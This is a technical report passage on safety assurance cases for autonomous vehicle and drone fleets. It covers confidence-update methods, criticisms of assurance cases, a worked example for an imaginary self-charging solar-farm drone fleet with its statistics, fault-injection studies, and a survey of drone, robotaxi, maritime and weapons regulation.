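The example robot patrols a nuclear store. It slows down above a set radiation level, and above a higher level it stops and waits for someone to recover it. In both states it ignores its operator, to prevent unsafe overrides. These rules could themselves create a hazard, because the robot would stop where radiation is highest and a person might have to go in to fetch it. A reviewer could raise this as a defeater, but automatic updating could not answer it.

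Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, address a narrower problem, which is how far confidence in a claim should fall after bad news. From $r$ successes and $s$ failures they calculate belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

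Nine successes in ten tests give a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 900 successes in 1,000, belief rises to 0.90 and uncertainty almost disappears, although the success rate is the same.

They apply this to software that detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. If it then missed ten cones in a row, adding those failures to the test results would lower the belief only to 0.952, because the old successes far outnumber them. Yet ten misses in a row may mean that something has changed, such as the lens getting dirty, and that the old tests no longer apply. Herd and Heinemann therefore raise confidence gradually while a measurement stays within its limit and cut it immediately when the limit is broken.

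The method was tested in a simulator, which has a record of every cone's position. A car on a real road has no record of the cones it missed, so it would need another source of that information, such as a map of roadworks or a second sensor. In November, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes. A car that fails to recognise such a closure may record an uneventful trip, and the method would then count that trip in the software's favour.

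### Criticism and replies

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. The standard example of this confirmation bias is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the case as paperwork.

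Paper compliance of this kind is hard to detect from outside, because a long document with every box filled in looks much like a careful one. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further published criticisms: people writing cases get too little guidance on building a good argument, cases capture uncertainty badly, and their value depends on the regulatory culture around them.

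There also seems to be little direct evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents. A fair comparison would need enough accidents to reveal a difference, and it would need similar companies with and without cases, because companies that write careful cases probably do other things carefully too. Most of the evidence for AMLAS comes from projects in healthcare, cars and aerospace, cited by Paterson and colleagues, that managed to apply it. These projects show that engineers can use the method, but not that the products became safer. In one project, deploying a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed hazards that its designers had not identified, and they had to revisit their original analysis.

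Defenders of assurance cases point to independent review as a safeguard against bias. *Assurance 2.0* agrees that good outside reviewers help, but notes that they usually arrive near the end, when changes are most expensive. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may still work for the developer, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021). Its author, Phil Koopman, contributed much of the standard's content. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while the development team's own experts judge its technical substance. The assessor and the experts could both miss a wrong assumption that the whole team shared.

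Requiring authors to list defeaters, or doubts about the argument, counteracts the bias earlier. Authors can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines whether language models can suggest doubts that people overlook. But listing doubts can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look rigorous without testing it, and of numerical confidence scores that a case's authors can manipulate. Having someone other than the case's authors choose the doubts would help, as would rewarding that person for finding serious ones.

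Publishing a case lets competitors, researchers and road crews raise doubts that neither the company nor its assessor considered. UL 4600 does not require publication, and Koopman notes that even the assessor's report gives the degree of conformance but not the contents of the case. Companies may want to keep a full case secret because it might reveal designs or help an attacker. But a summary can leave out too much. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had the published argument but not the underlying hazard analysis, and could not tell whether one existed. A fleet operator could withhold its software designs and still publish its claims, its assumptions, its unresolved doubts and the limits at which it would stop its vehicles.

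## A worked assurance case for a self-charging drone fleet

This example uses an imaginary fleet of fifty drones that inspect a solar farm, charge themselves and fly again while two people supervise them. The test results are also invented, but the assurance case has to cover faults that stranded or destroyed vehicles in real fleets.

### The fleet and its top claim

The farm is a fenced rectangle three kilometres by two, half a kilometre from the nearest public road. Each drone makes 20 flights a day of about 15 minutes, so the fleet makes 1,000 a day. Between flights, a drone charges for half an hour at one of 40 shared docks. The site also has 20 plain landing pads for drones that cannot use a dock. The dispatch software never allows more than 20 drones in the air at once, so each supervisor watches at most ten.

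The case holds only within a stated operating domain. The drones fly between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., below 60 metres, at 0 to 35°C, in winds of up to 10 metres per second and rain of up to 2 millimetres an hour. Two trained supervisors must be on duty, and nobody may enter the docking yard during flights.

The top claim is that, inside this domain, the fleet injures someone less than once in 1,000 years. Real cases can be vaguer. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes one for a system that authorises drone flights, with the claim that a drone "can safely complete its intended mission in the specified environmental conditions". This claim doesn't quantify "safely" and covers only one drone at a time.

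Nobody can test a 1,000-year claim directly, so the engineers work back to events they can count. About 30 people work outdoors on the farm. If a falling drone injures anyone whose surrounding five square metres it lands in, those areas cover 150 of the farm's six million square metres. A drone that falls at a random spot then has a one in 40,000 chance of injuring someone, and the top claim allows 40 falls a year. The engineers set two limits that use up less than half of that:

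- Fewer than 3 flights in 100,000 end in a loss of control, which means coming down anywhere except a dock or a pad. This allows 11 falls a year.
- Fewer than one day in 1,000 has a fleet-wide failure that brings down all 20 drones in the air. This allows about seven falls a year on average.

The weakest assumption is that a drone comes down at a random spot. People and drones both tend to gather near the docks, which is why the yard is closed during flights. The claim would still hold if the chance of hitting someone were twice as high, but not if it were three times as high.

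### Seven claims and the best reasons to doubt them

| Subject | Claim | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Every normal flight ends with at least 20% charge | Flights in the strongest permitted wind with batteries near retirement | The software overestimates what an old battery holds |
| Charging | A fault at a dock burns at most one drone | Tests with worn contacts, and a fire test at the docks' real spacing | A broken temperature sensor reports a cool battery |
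| Fitness to fly | Checks find faults before they bring a drone down | Trials with deliberately damaged parts | No sensor responds to a cracked propeller |
| Separation | Drones stay at least five metres apart | A formal model of the route-booking rules, simulations and flights | Several sensors share one calibration error |
| Lost link | Any number of drones can lose contact and land on pads | Radio tests and drills with the dispatch server off | A half-failed server still sends routine messages |
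| Supervision | Someone answers each urgent request before the drone's reserve runs out | Unannounced drills with 20 requests at once | Answers take longer in a real emergency |
| Override | A stop command works in every phase of flight | Tests that send it at every stage and during every change of mode | The software drops a command that arrives during a change of mode |

The separation defeater comes from a similar claim in *Defeater Cards* about a drone's system for detecting other aircraft. That case relied on the assumption that combining several sensors provides redundancy. But if the sensors share a calibration error, combining them can amplify the error, because they agree on the wrong position.

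The supervision claim holds by only a small margin. If 20 drones ask for help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, two supervisors finish in five minutes, about a minute before the drones' reserves run out. If each answer took 40 seconds, the last two drones would have to land before a supervisor reached them.

### The lost-link branch in full

- Claim L: If any number of drones lose contact with the dispatch server, each lands on its own pad without hitting another.
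  - Context: Up to 20 drones in the air, inside the operating domain.
  - Strategy: Follow the drones from the loss of contact to the landing.
  - Claim L1: Each drone detects the loss within two seconds.
    - Evidence: Drones did so in all 300 tests in which engineers cut the radio.
  - Claim L2: No two drones ever hold the same pad.
    - Assumption: Any double booking would also show up with only three drones.
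    - Evidence: A model checker tried every order in which three drones and the server could book, swap and release pads, and found no double booking.
  - Claim L3: Every drone can reach its pad with at least 10% charge.
    - Evidence: In 40 flights against a wind of 10 metres per second with old batteries, the lowest charge on landing was 13%.
  - Claim L4: Twenty drones can land together and stay at least five metres apart.
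    - Evidence: The smallest gap was 7.1 metres in 10,000 simulated server failures and 5.4 metres in 60 drills with real drones.

In the 23rd drill, two drones flew to the same pad because the server had gone down halfway through a swap. The formal model treated a swap as a single step, so it could not represent this fault. The engineers changed the software so that a drone keeps its old pad until the new booking is complete. They also split the step in the model, ran the model checker again and restarted the count of drills from zero, so all 60 drills in the case came after the change.

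Under L4, the gap was 1.7 metres smaller for the real drones than in the simulator. A 61st drill could easily break the five-metre limit. Moving the pads further apart would be a better response than adjusting the simulator to match the drills.

The main remaining doubt is about how the drills simulated a server failure. Engineers switched the server off, but a real server may fail more gradually. If its planning software froze while another program kept sending routine messages, no drone would detect the failure. The engineers therefore made the drones reset their timers only when a message contains a freshly calculated plan, and ran 30 more drills with the planner frozen. Any server update is recorded as a reason to reopen this doubt.

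### What each kind of evidence can show

Field tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out. A model checker examines every state that a simplified system can reach, but the number of states makes this difficult. If each drone can be in one of six states, such as charging or landing, 50 drones have about $8 \times 10^{38}$ combinations. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes one line of research in which checking detailed robot controllers was feasible for fewer than four robots. Other methods handle more robots but leave out their physical motion.

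One shortcut is to count how many drones are in each state, ignoring which ones they are. For 50 drones, this leaves about 3.5 million combinations, which a computer can check. Checking this model could show that the docks never overflow, but not that two drones never collide, because the model doesn't include their positions.

Simulation adds positions and motion, and it is easy to run thousands of times, but it can produce only the faults its programmers made possible. Hardware tests include real radios, motors and gusts of wind, but each test takes time and may break a drone.

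The value of field records depends on what the operator logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish between them. They show that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

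### Five robots and a fire exit

Since each method misses something, engineers can apply several to the same requirement and compare the results. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, call this a corroborative approach and try it on the cloakroom robots from AERoS. Five robots in an arena 3.7 metres square searched for three carriers, small platforms that hold coats, and took them to a delivery area. The robots had to stay out of a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could be in an amber strip around it.

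The team tested this at four levels:

1. A simple simulation ran 1,000 times, for 200 seconds each. It assumed that robots detect objects perfectly, and carriers vanished on delivery.
2. A detailed simulation with friction, collisions and sensor noise ran ten times, using the same code as the real robots.
3. A formal model took its probabilities from the two simulations. A model checker called PRISM then calculated how likely the robots were to break the rules.
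4. Real robots did the task five times while a separate camera system tracked them, so faults in the robots' own sensors could not distort the results.

Every level found that robots entered the red zone. The levels disagreed about how much:

| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation (seconds) | Real robots (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 | 73 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 | 44 |
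| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 | 80 |

The simple simulation gave the most optimistic results. In the model built from it, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 time steps, compared with 46 in the model built from the detailed simulation. The team averaged the runs before building these models, so the step counts are not strictly comparable with the times for real robots.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected differences, because the robots wander at random and small errors in a simulation add up. Five real trials are too few to separate chance from a flaw in the simulator. The cameras also lost sight of robots under carriers, once for nearly 23 seconds.

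The agreement still justifies a redesign, and the team suggests marking the exit with a radio beacon that robots would avoid. Agreement that the robots were safe would have been much weaker evidence. The formal model would have repeated any mistake in the simulations that supplied its numbers, and five trials without a failure would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

### A hundred days without a loss

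Suppose the drone fleet now completes a 100-day trial without losing control of a single flight. That does not prove the risk is zero. If each flight fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ flights in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it has had no complications so far.

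The trial contains 100,000 flights, so the bound is 3 in 100,000 per flight, which just meets the first limit. For a failure that stops the whole fleet, the trial contains only 100 fleet-days, and the bound is 3% a day. That is 30 times the second limit. The same hundred days contain even fewer trials of some other failures:

| Failure | Trials in 100 days | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of one drone | 100,000 flights | 3 in 100,000 per flight |
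| Fleet-wide failure | 100 days | 3% per day |
| Stop command fails | 50 commands | 6% per command |
| Fault that affects the whole fleet in rain | 8 rainy days | 31% per rainy day |

The last two rows use the exact formula, because $3/n$ overstates the bound for small samples.

The bound on fleet-wide failures is too high to support the top claim. At 3% a day, the fleet could have 11 fleet-wide failures a year and drop 20 drones each time. Together with the single losses, that would mean about 230 falls a year and one injury in roughly 170 years. To lower the bound to one day in 1,000 by waiting, the operator would need 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years without changing the software.

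Adding drones to the fleet would not shorten the wait for evidence about fleet-wide failures. A fleet of 500 would make a million flights in 100 days, which would reduce the per-flight bound to 3 in a million, but it would still provide only 100 fleet-days. Each fleet-wide failure would also bring down 200 drones, because ten times as many would be in the air. Ten separate fleets would provide 1,000 fleet-days in the same period, but only if they did not share a server, an update or anything else that could stop them together.

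Even the 100,000 flights may be weaker evidence than they appear. The formula assumes that flights fail independently, but bad weather or a corrupted computer can cause several failures in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that, in some circumstances, a perfect record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. If outcomes tend to repeat, a long run of successes may mean only that the fleet has not yet met the condition that starts a run of failures.

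### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately creating a fault to see how the system responds. It is most useful for protections that ordinary flights rarely use, such as the stop command.

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system for several drones that their group had developed over eight years. Their test software started simulated flights and sent commands at varied moments, sometimes adding wind, poor satellite positioning or a breached geofence. It ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours. The drone did something wrong in 77 of them, and the team traced these to 11 apparent faults, of which eight were genuine and three were mistakes in the test software.

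One fault would defeat the override claim. When a pilot tried to take control within one second of the start of take-off, the drone did not respond in any of the 20 runs. Between one and five seconds, it did not respond to 65% of commands, and after five seconds it responded to all of them. This happened because the software was briefly in a mode at the start of take-off that did not accept the change to pilot control.

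In 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the developers had found only one of the eight faults, and it was not this one. Even hundreds of successful flights are poor evidence that a command works if nobody sends it during the few seconds when it would fail.

Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the faults on a real six-propeller drone, and four recurred. In one of these, the drone switched rapidly between landing and flying on, and a pilot had to save it from a crash. The two faults that did not recur both involved geofences, which the simulator seems to have represented badly. A fleet operator should therefore not rely on simulation alone to support a claim about geofences. The study covers only one system, and random testing cannot show that no faults remain.

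### Drills instead of waiting

Drills attack the fleet-wide bound by creating the rare event. For a server failure to bring down the fleet, the server has to fail and the drones then have to land badly. Sixty clean drills give a bound of 5% on a bad landing. If the server has run for 150 days without failing, including 50 before the trial, the bound on its failure is 2% a day. Multiplying the two gives

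$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$$

or one day in 1,000, which meets the limit without an eight-year wait. The engineers can be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold. The result is also pessimistic in one respect, because a bad landing would usually damage a few drones and not all 20.

But it uses up the whole allowance on server failures, and a faulty update, a wrong map or jammed satellite signals could also stop the fleet. With 300 clean drills, or three a day for 100 days, the bound for server failures would fall to one day in 5,000 and leave room for other causes. The drills would have to vary in weather, time of day and number of drones, since 300 repetitions of the same easy landing would add little evidence.

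### Growing in stages

Starting with a few drones limits the harm if the case is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation a clean record justifies. Let $P_0$ be the engineers' confidence, before the first flight, that the design has no dangerous fault. After a period without mishaps, the chance of getting through another period $k$ times as long is at least

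$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,x^{k+1}}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,x}$$

Here $x$ is the chance that a faulty design would have survived the first period. Nobody knows $x$, so the formula uses the worst value. If $P_0$ is 82%, the worst $x$ is about 0.48, and the operator can be 95% confident of repeating the first period without a mishap. Each stage can then be as long, in drone-days, as everything before it:

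| Stage | Drones | Days | Total drone-days by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 300 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 600 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 50 | 24 | 2,400 |

The result depends heavily on $P_0$. Bishop and colleagues think high confidence in a fault-free design is plausible only for very simple systems, such as a well-verified safety monitor in a controlled environment. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends such monitors for vehicles that rely on learned software. At the solar farm, the runtime monitor could support a high $P_0$ for keeping drones on the site, but probably not for preventing every kind of collision.

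The formula also assumes that nothing relevant changes as the fleet grows. With two drones in the air, only one pair can collide, but with 20 there are 190 pairs. Early stages without failures are therefore good evidence about motors and batteries but poor evidence that drones in a larger fleet will keep a safe distance from each other, so the operator has to repeat the drills at each fleet size.

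In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that a company may have to release a vehicle while its safety is still uncertain, and argue that this can be tolerable if the expected risk is acceptable and feedback from operation quickly reduces the uncertainty. Growing the fleet in stages meets that condition only if the operator is willing to stop between stages.

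Running two software versions limits the damage from a bad update. If 25 drones keep the old version, an error in the new one should stop only half the fleet. However, the evidence for each version is weaker, because each makes only 50,000 flights in 100 days and its per-flight bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. Drones on different versions also have to avoid each other safely, which needs its own tests. Both versions would still fail together if they shared a faulty server.

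### What would stop the release

The engineers should write the release criteria before the trial, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. They would refuse to release the full fleet after any of these:

- One loss of control in the 100 days. This raises the bound to about 4.7 in 100,000, and the fleet would need roughly two more months without another loss to meet the limit.
- A stop command that fails in any phase of flight, even in simulation, until a test on a real drone shows that the fault is in the simulator.
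- A drill in which drones come within five metres of each other or one misses its pad.
- A real test that comes out worse than the simulation by more than the safety margin.
- An unanswered defeater against any of the seven claims.

The US regulator's *Airworthiness Criteria* (Federal Register, 2024) sets comparable requirements for a real delivery drone, Wing's Hummingbird, with up to 20 aircraft per pilot. Wing must complete its reliability flights without a failure that causes a crash, a loss of control or an escape from the permitted area. It must also test probable failures, such as a lost link, with the maximum number of aircraft per pilot. The tests may not depend on exceptional piloting or extra maintenance, and ground equipment may not exceed its minimum specification, so Wing cannot test a better-kept fleet than the one it will operate.

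An industry group objected that a single failure should not restart the count of flight hours if the company has found and fixed the cause. The FAA replied that the consequence depends on how much redesign the fix needs, and that the count may go back to zero. The solar farm's engineers reset their own count of drills to zero after the 23rd drill.

### What would void the case in service

Some events should suspend approval at once, and others should reopen only part of the case:

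| Event | Part of the case in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An injury, or a fleet-wide failure | All of it | Land the fleet and stop new flights |
| An unexplained loss of one drone | Every claim that could explain it | Stop flights that share a possible cause |
| A server update | Separation, lost link, supervision and override | Repeat the tests and drills before full service |
| A new type of battery | Energy and charging | Keep drones with that battery on the ground until tests are complete |
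| Only one supervisor on duty | Supervision | Reduce the number of drones in the air |

One fleet-wide failure is enough to suspend everything, because the operator cannot tell from a single event whether the fleet meets the limit, and waiting for a second would put another 20 drones at risk. This rule could suspend an acceptable fleet, since one that exactly met the limit would have about a 10% chance of a fleet-wide failure in its first 100 days. A fleet that failed every 50 days on average would have an 87% chance over the same period.

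Moving to another solar farm would take the fleet outside its operating domain, but its old record would still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which an autonomous vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its safety only from 84% to 90%. More old evidence would add little, because the remaining doubt is whether the new setting is harder than the old one.

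Relaxing the rules of an assurance case in daily work can gradually invalidate it. For example, supervisors might start to accept landings at 15% charge because nothing has gone wrong. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) argues that a safety measurement should stay the same even when the operator changes the rule behind it. The log should therefore keep counting every landing below 20%, because the energy claim and its tests still depend on that figure.

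## What regulators require

The engineers at the imaginary solar farm set their own limits, but a real operator has to satisfy a regulator. Most regulators write their rules for individual vehicles, and several of the rules that matter most to self-maintaining fleets were not yet in force in early December 2026.

### Part 108, the proposed American drone rule

Part 108 would replace most of the individual waivers and exemptions that American companies now need to fly drones beyond their operators' sight. FAA and TSA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and took comments until 6 October. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on right of way and the equipment that aircraft use to broadcast their positions (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July. It was still under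 review on 3 December, with a deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Everything below describes the proposal, and the final text may differ.

The proposal moves responsibility from a pilot to a company. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. According to Pilot Institute, a drone training company, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the model of drone being flown and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

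The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, summarises section 108.210(b) as a ban on assigning a coordinator more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer's manual would state the ratio of drones to coordinators, and the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. The ratio would depend heavily on what counts as an emergency. A manufacturer that tested a coordinator with one failing drone out of 20 would get a far higher ratio than one that tested a coordinator when all 20 needed help at the same time.

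NBAA (2025), the American business-aviation association, reads section 108.310(a) as requiring a coordinator only where the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. If that is right, a manufacturer could certify a fleet that nobody watches in flight, although the operations supervisor would still be accountable for it.

An operator would have to prove different things depending on the size of its fleet. Smaller operations need a permit, which is quick to get and lasts 24 months. Larger or riskier ones need a certificate, which involves a closer review, a training programme and a safety management system (a documented, company-wide process for finding and reducing risks). A permit covers up to 25 active aircraft for surveying and inspection, 100 for parcel delivery and 10 for farming. The solar farm's 50 drones would therefore need a certificate.

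The manufacturer would have to show that the drone meets industry standards that the FAA has accepted, some of which do not exist yet. It would file a declaration of compliance instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. It would also have to collect flight data from its drones and keep that data for at least two years.

The proposal forbids flight with a known or suspected deficiency and requires operators to follow the manufacturer's maintenance methods, but lets operators decide who is qualified to do the work. A crack that no sensor can detect is neither known nor suspected, so a drone could comply with the deficiency rule on every flight until its propeller broke. The quality of the manufacturer's inspection schedule therefore matters more than that rule. *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that a separate,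 final FAA rule will let owners of some drones use inspection programmes from the manufacturer or write their own from 11 January 2027.

Operators would have to show adequate radio coverage where they want to fly and have procedures for a lost link. They would report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication to the FAA.

The most unusual provision limits human override. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's digest of the public comments, explains that coordinators would issue high-level commands through the automated system and would not fly the aircraft directly. In *Comments BVLOS DOT Letter* (Crenshaw, 2025), the US Chamber of Commerce interprets section 108.810 as prohibiting any feature for manual flight. A coordinator could presumably still pause or recall a drone, but not steer it. This would matter little for a fleet, since one person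 cannot steer 20 drones anyway, but it would matter more for a police team that needs to move a single drone around a building.

The design rules deal with failures inside one aircraft. No single failure may disable the power system, and the drone must stay under control if part of its propulsion fails. The Chamber argues that the second requirement would effectively exclude drones with four propellers. Most docked drones now on sale have four. DJI's models face another obstacle, because the proposal accepts only aircraft made in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement.

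### SORA in Europe and Britain

European regulators start from the risk of a particular operation. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. An operator completes it and submits the result to its national authority, which grants or refuses permission. The UK made its own version the standard route on 23 April 2025, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the current edition, SORA 2.5, later that year.

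The operator first scores the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the risk of meeting other aircraft. Together the scores give a level from I to VI, which determines how strictly the operator has to meet safety objectives for maintenance, radio links, crew training, emergency procedures and outside services. At low levels a declaration is often enough. At higher levels the authority wants evidence, and at the highest it also wants an independent check. EASA itself examines the drone's design at level IV and requires a type certificate, like an airliner's, at levels V and VI.

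SORA gives more credit than Part 108 does for local precautions such as a fence, and its requirements depend less on how many drones a company owns. Neither sets a number of drones per person. SORA's rules on containing a drone within its permitted area cover failures of outside systems that support the flight, which could include a dispatch server.

SORA's scale works less well for large fleets, however. In the mathematical model behind it, each level corresponds to a maximum rate of losing control. Level I allows one loss in ten flight hours, level II one in 100, and so on to one in a million at level VI. A drone less than a metre across, flying over a solar farm with about five people per square kilometre and little other air traffic, would typically be assigned level II.

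A limit of one loss per 100 flight hours may be tolerable for a single drone that flies an hour a week. The solar farm's fleet makes 1,000 quarter-hour flights a day, or 250 hours, so the same limit would allow two or three losses a day and about 900 a year, compared with the 40 that the farm's engineers allowed themselves. Real drones at level II are presumably much more reliable than the model's limit, and an authority can ask for more. But a limit per flight hour lets the number of accidents over the same people grow in proportion to the fleet.

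### Robotaxis in California

In California a robotaxi company has to satisfy two agencies. One, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), decides whether the cars may drive. The company must certify that each driverless car can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure and has a two-way link to remote staff. It must also supply a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the car. These are mostly the company's own statements. In April 2025 the DMV published a draft rewrite of its rules that would add a safety case, set qualifications for remote staff and let the department limit a company's fleet size as a penalty.

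The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. It requires a passenger safety plan and regular reports on the service. In August 2025 it opened a new proceeding on robotaxi rules, in which companies and cities have since argued about San Francisco's December power cut.

The state law AB 1777 comes closest to a rule about whole fleets. Since 1 July 2026, it has required companies to maintain an emergency phone line for police and firefighters. An emergency official can also send a company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

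A person on the scene can trigger this override, and it covers every car at once. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. A car that has a flat battery or is blocked by another car cannot leave, and one that has lost its connection will not receive the instruction. The law sets no ratio of cars to remote staff and doesn't require a company to show in advance that it could clear an area.

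In November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had been driving into closed lanes. The DMV can therefore restrict a whole fleet without any test, but only after something has gone wrong.

### The UN regulation and China's rules

Many countries approve cars under UN regulations, which let a manufacturer obtain one approval and sell in all the countries that apply them. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it for a vote in June. Such regulations need at least six months' notice, so it could not take effect before about January 2027. The United States and China do not belong to the agreement behind the regulation, so the UN has prepared a parallel text for them, which each country would have to turn into national law.

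The draft makes the safety case a legal requirement. A manufacturer has to show the approval authority that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and submit to an audit of its safety management. The authority then checks the case with tests on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the cars in service and report safety problems.

This is the strongest requirement for proof in any of the road rules, but the approval covers only a type of driving system. A careful authority could ask what happens when a server fails and 500 cars stop. The answer depends partly on the operator, which runs the server, employs the remote staff and chooses where the cars go. If a different company built the cars, that company's safety case might not cover those subjects.

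China is the only one of these jurisdictions that sets a numerical limit on remote supervision. Its transport ministry's trial guidelines, issued in December 2023, let driverless taxis use remote safety officers instead of someone in the car, but each officer may supervise no more than three vehicles. Waymo's disclosed figures work out at roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, far more than China's limit, though the jobs differ because Waymo's assistants only advise.

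At three cars per officer, a fleet of 500 would need 167 officers on duty. That many officers would help greatly when requests overload the staff, as in San Francisco's power cut, where the cars were connected and waiting for answers. They would have done little in Wuhan if the cars lost their connection, as seems likely, because the officers could not have reached them.

After the Wuhan outage, China suspended new permits for driverless cars in April 2026 and later lifted the suspension. Such a pause stops fleets from growing while investigators look for the cause, but its value depends on what they learn. The mandatory standard due in July 2027 would address the lost link more directly than any ratio could, if it keeps the draft's requirement that cars manage risk without a remote driver.

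### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is introducing its code for autonomous ships in two stages. A voluntary code was scheduled to go before its safety committee in May 2026. A mandatory version is to follow by July 2030 and take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, the code is binding only where a national authority chooses to apply it.

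Under the code, the shipowner describes how the ship will operate, defines the conditions it can handle, assesses the risks and satisfies the country whose flag the ship flies. If the ship leaves those conditions or loses its link, it has to enter a fallback state that the designers chose in advance, such as holding its position. IMO's working groups agreed that every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time, so a vessel cannot receive valid orders from two commanders at once.

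The code is meant for cargo ships already covered by the main safety convention, which generally excludes warships and cargo ships under 500 gross tonnes. It therefore mostly doesn't apply to *Defiant*, the Navy's refuelling trials or the small boats that spend months at sea. The vessels that have operated the most without people will instead fall under national rules or the Navy's own.

### Weapons

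US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. The January 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon, and need not approve each attack.

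Senior department officials review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the directive exempts some defensive systems and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Testing has to show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts. Operators need clear procedures for switching it on and off, and the department's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

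The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the period and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. This requirement resembles a permission that expires, and it works without a radio link. For weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen, the directive also bars an uncrewed platform from picking new targets when it loses communications.

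The directive is internal policy, not law, so the defence secretary can change it, though Congress has required the department to report any change. It does not specify how many weapons one operator may control, and it does not cover how an unarmed fleet charges or repairs itself.

International rules on autonomous weapons are further away, and no treaty on them is in force. An expert group in Geneva, working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. Its drafts would limit where, for how long and on what scale these weapons operate. The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks.

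### Does anyone test a whole fleet?

None of these regimes appears to require a company to make its whole fleet fail together and show what happens. Some come closer than others:

| Regime | What it approves | Limit on vehicles per person | Closest approach to a fleet-wide failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 108 (proposed) | A drone design and an operator | What a coordinator can manage in an emergency | Operators report failures of shared data services |
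| SORA | One operation | None fixed | Containment covers failures of outside systems |
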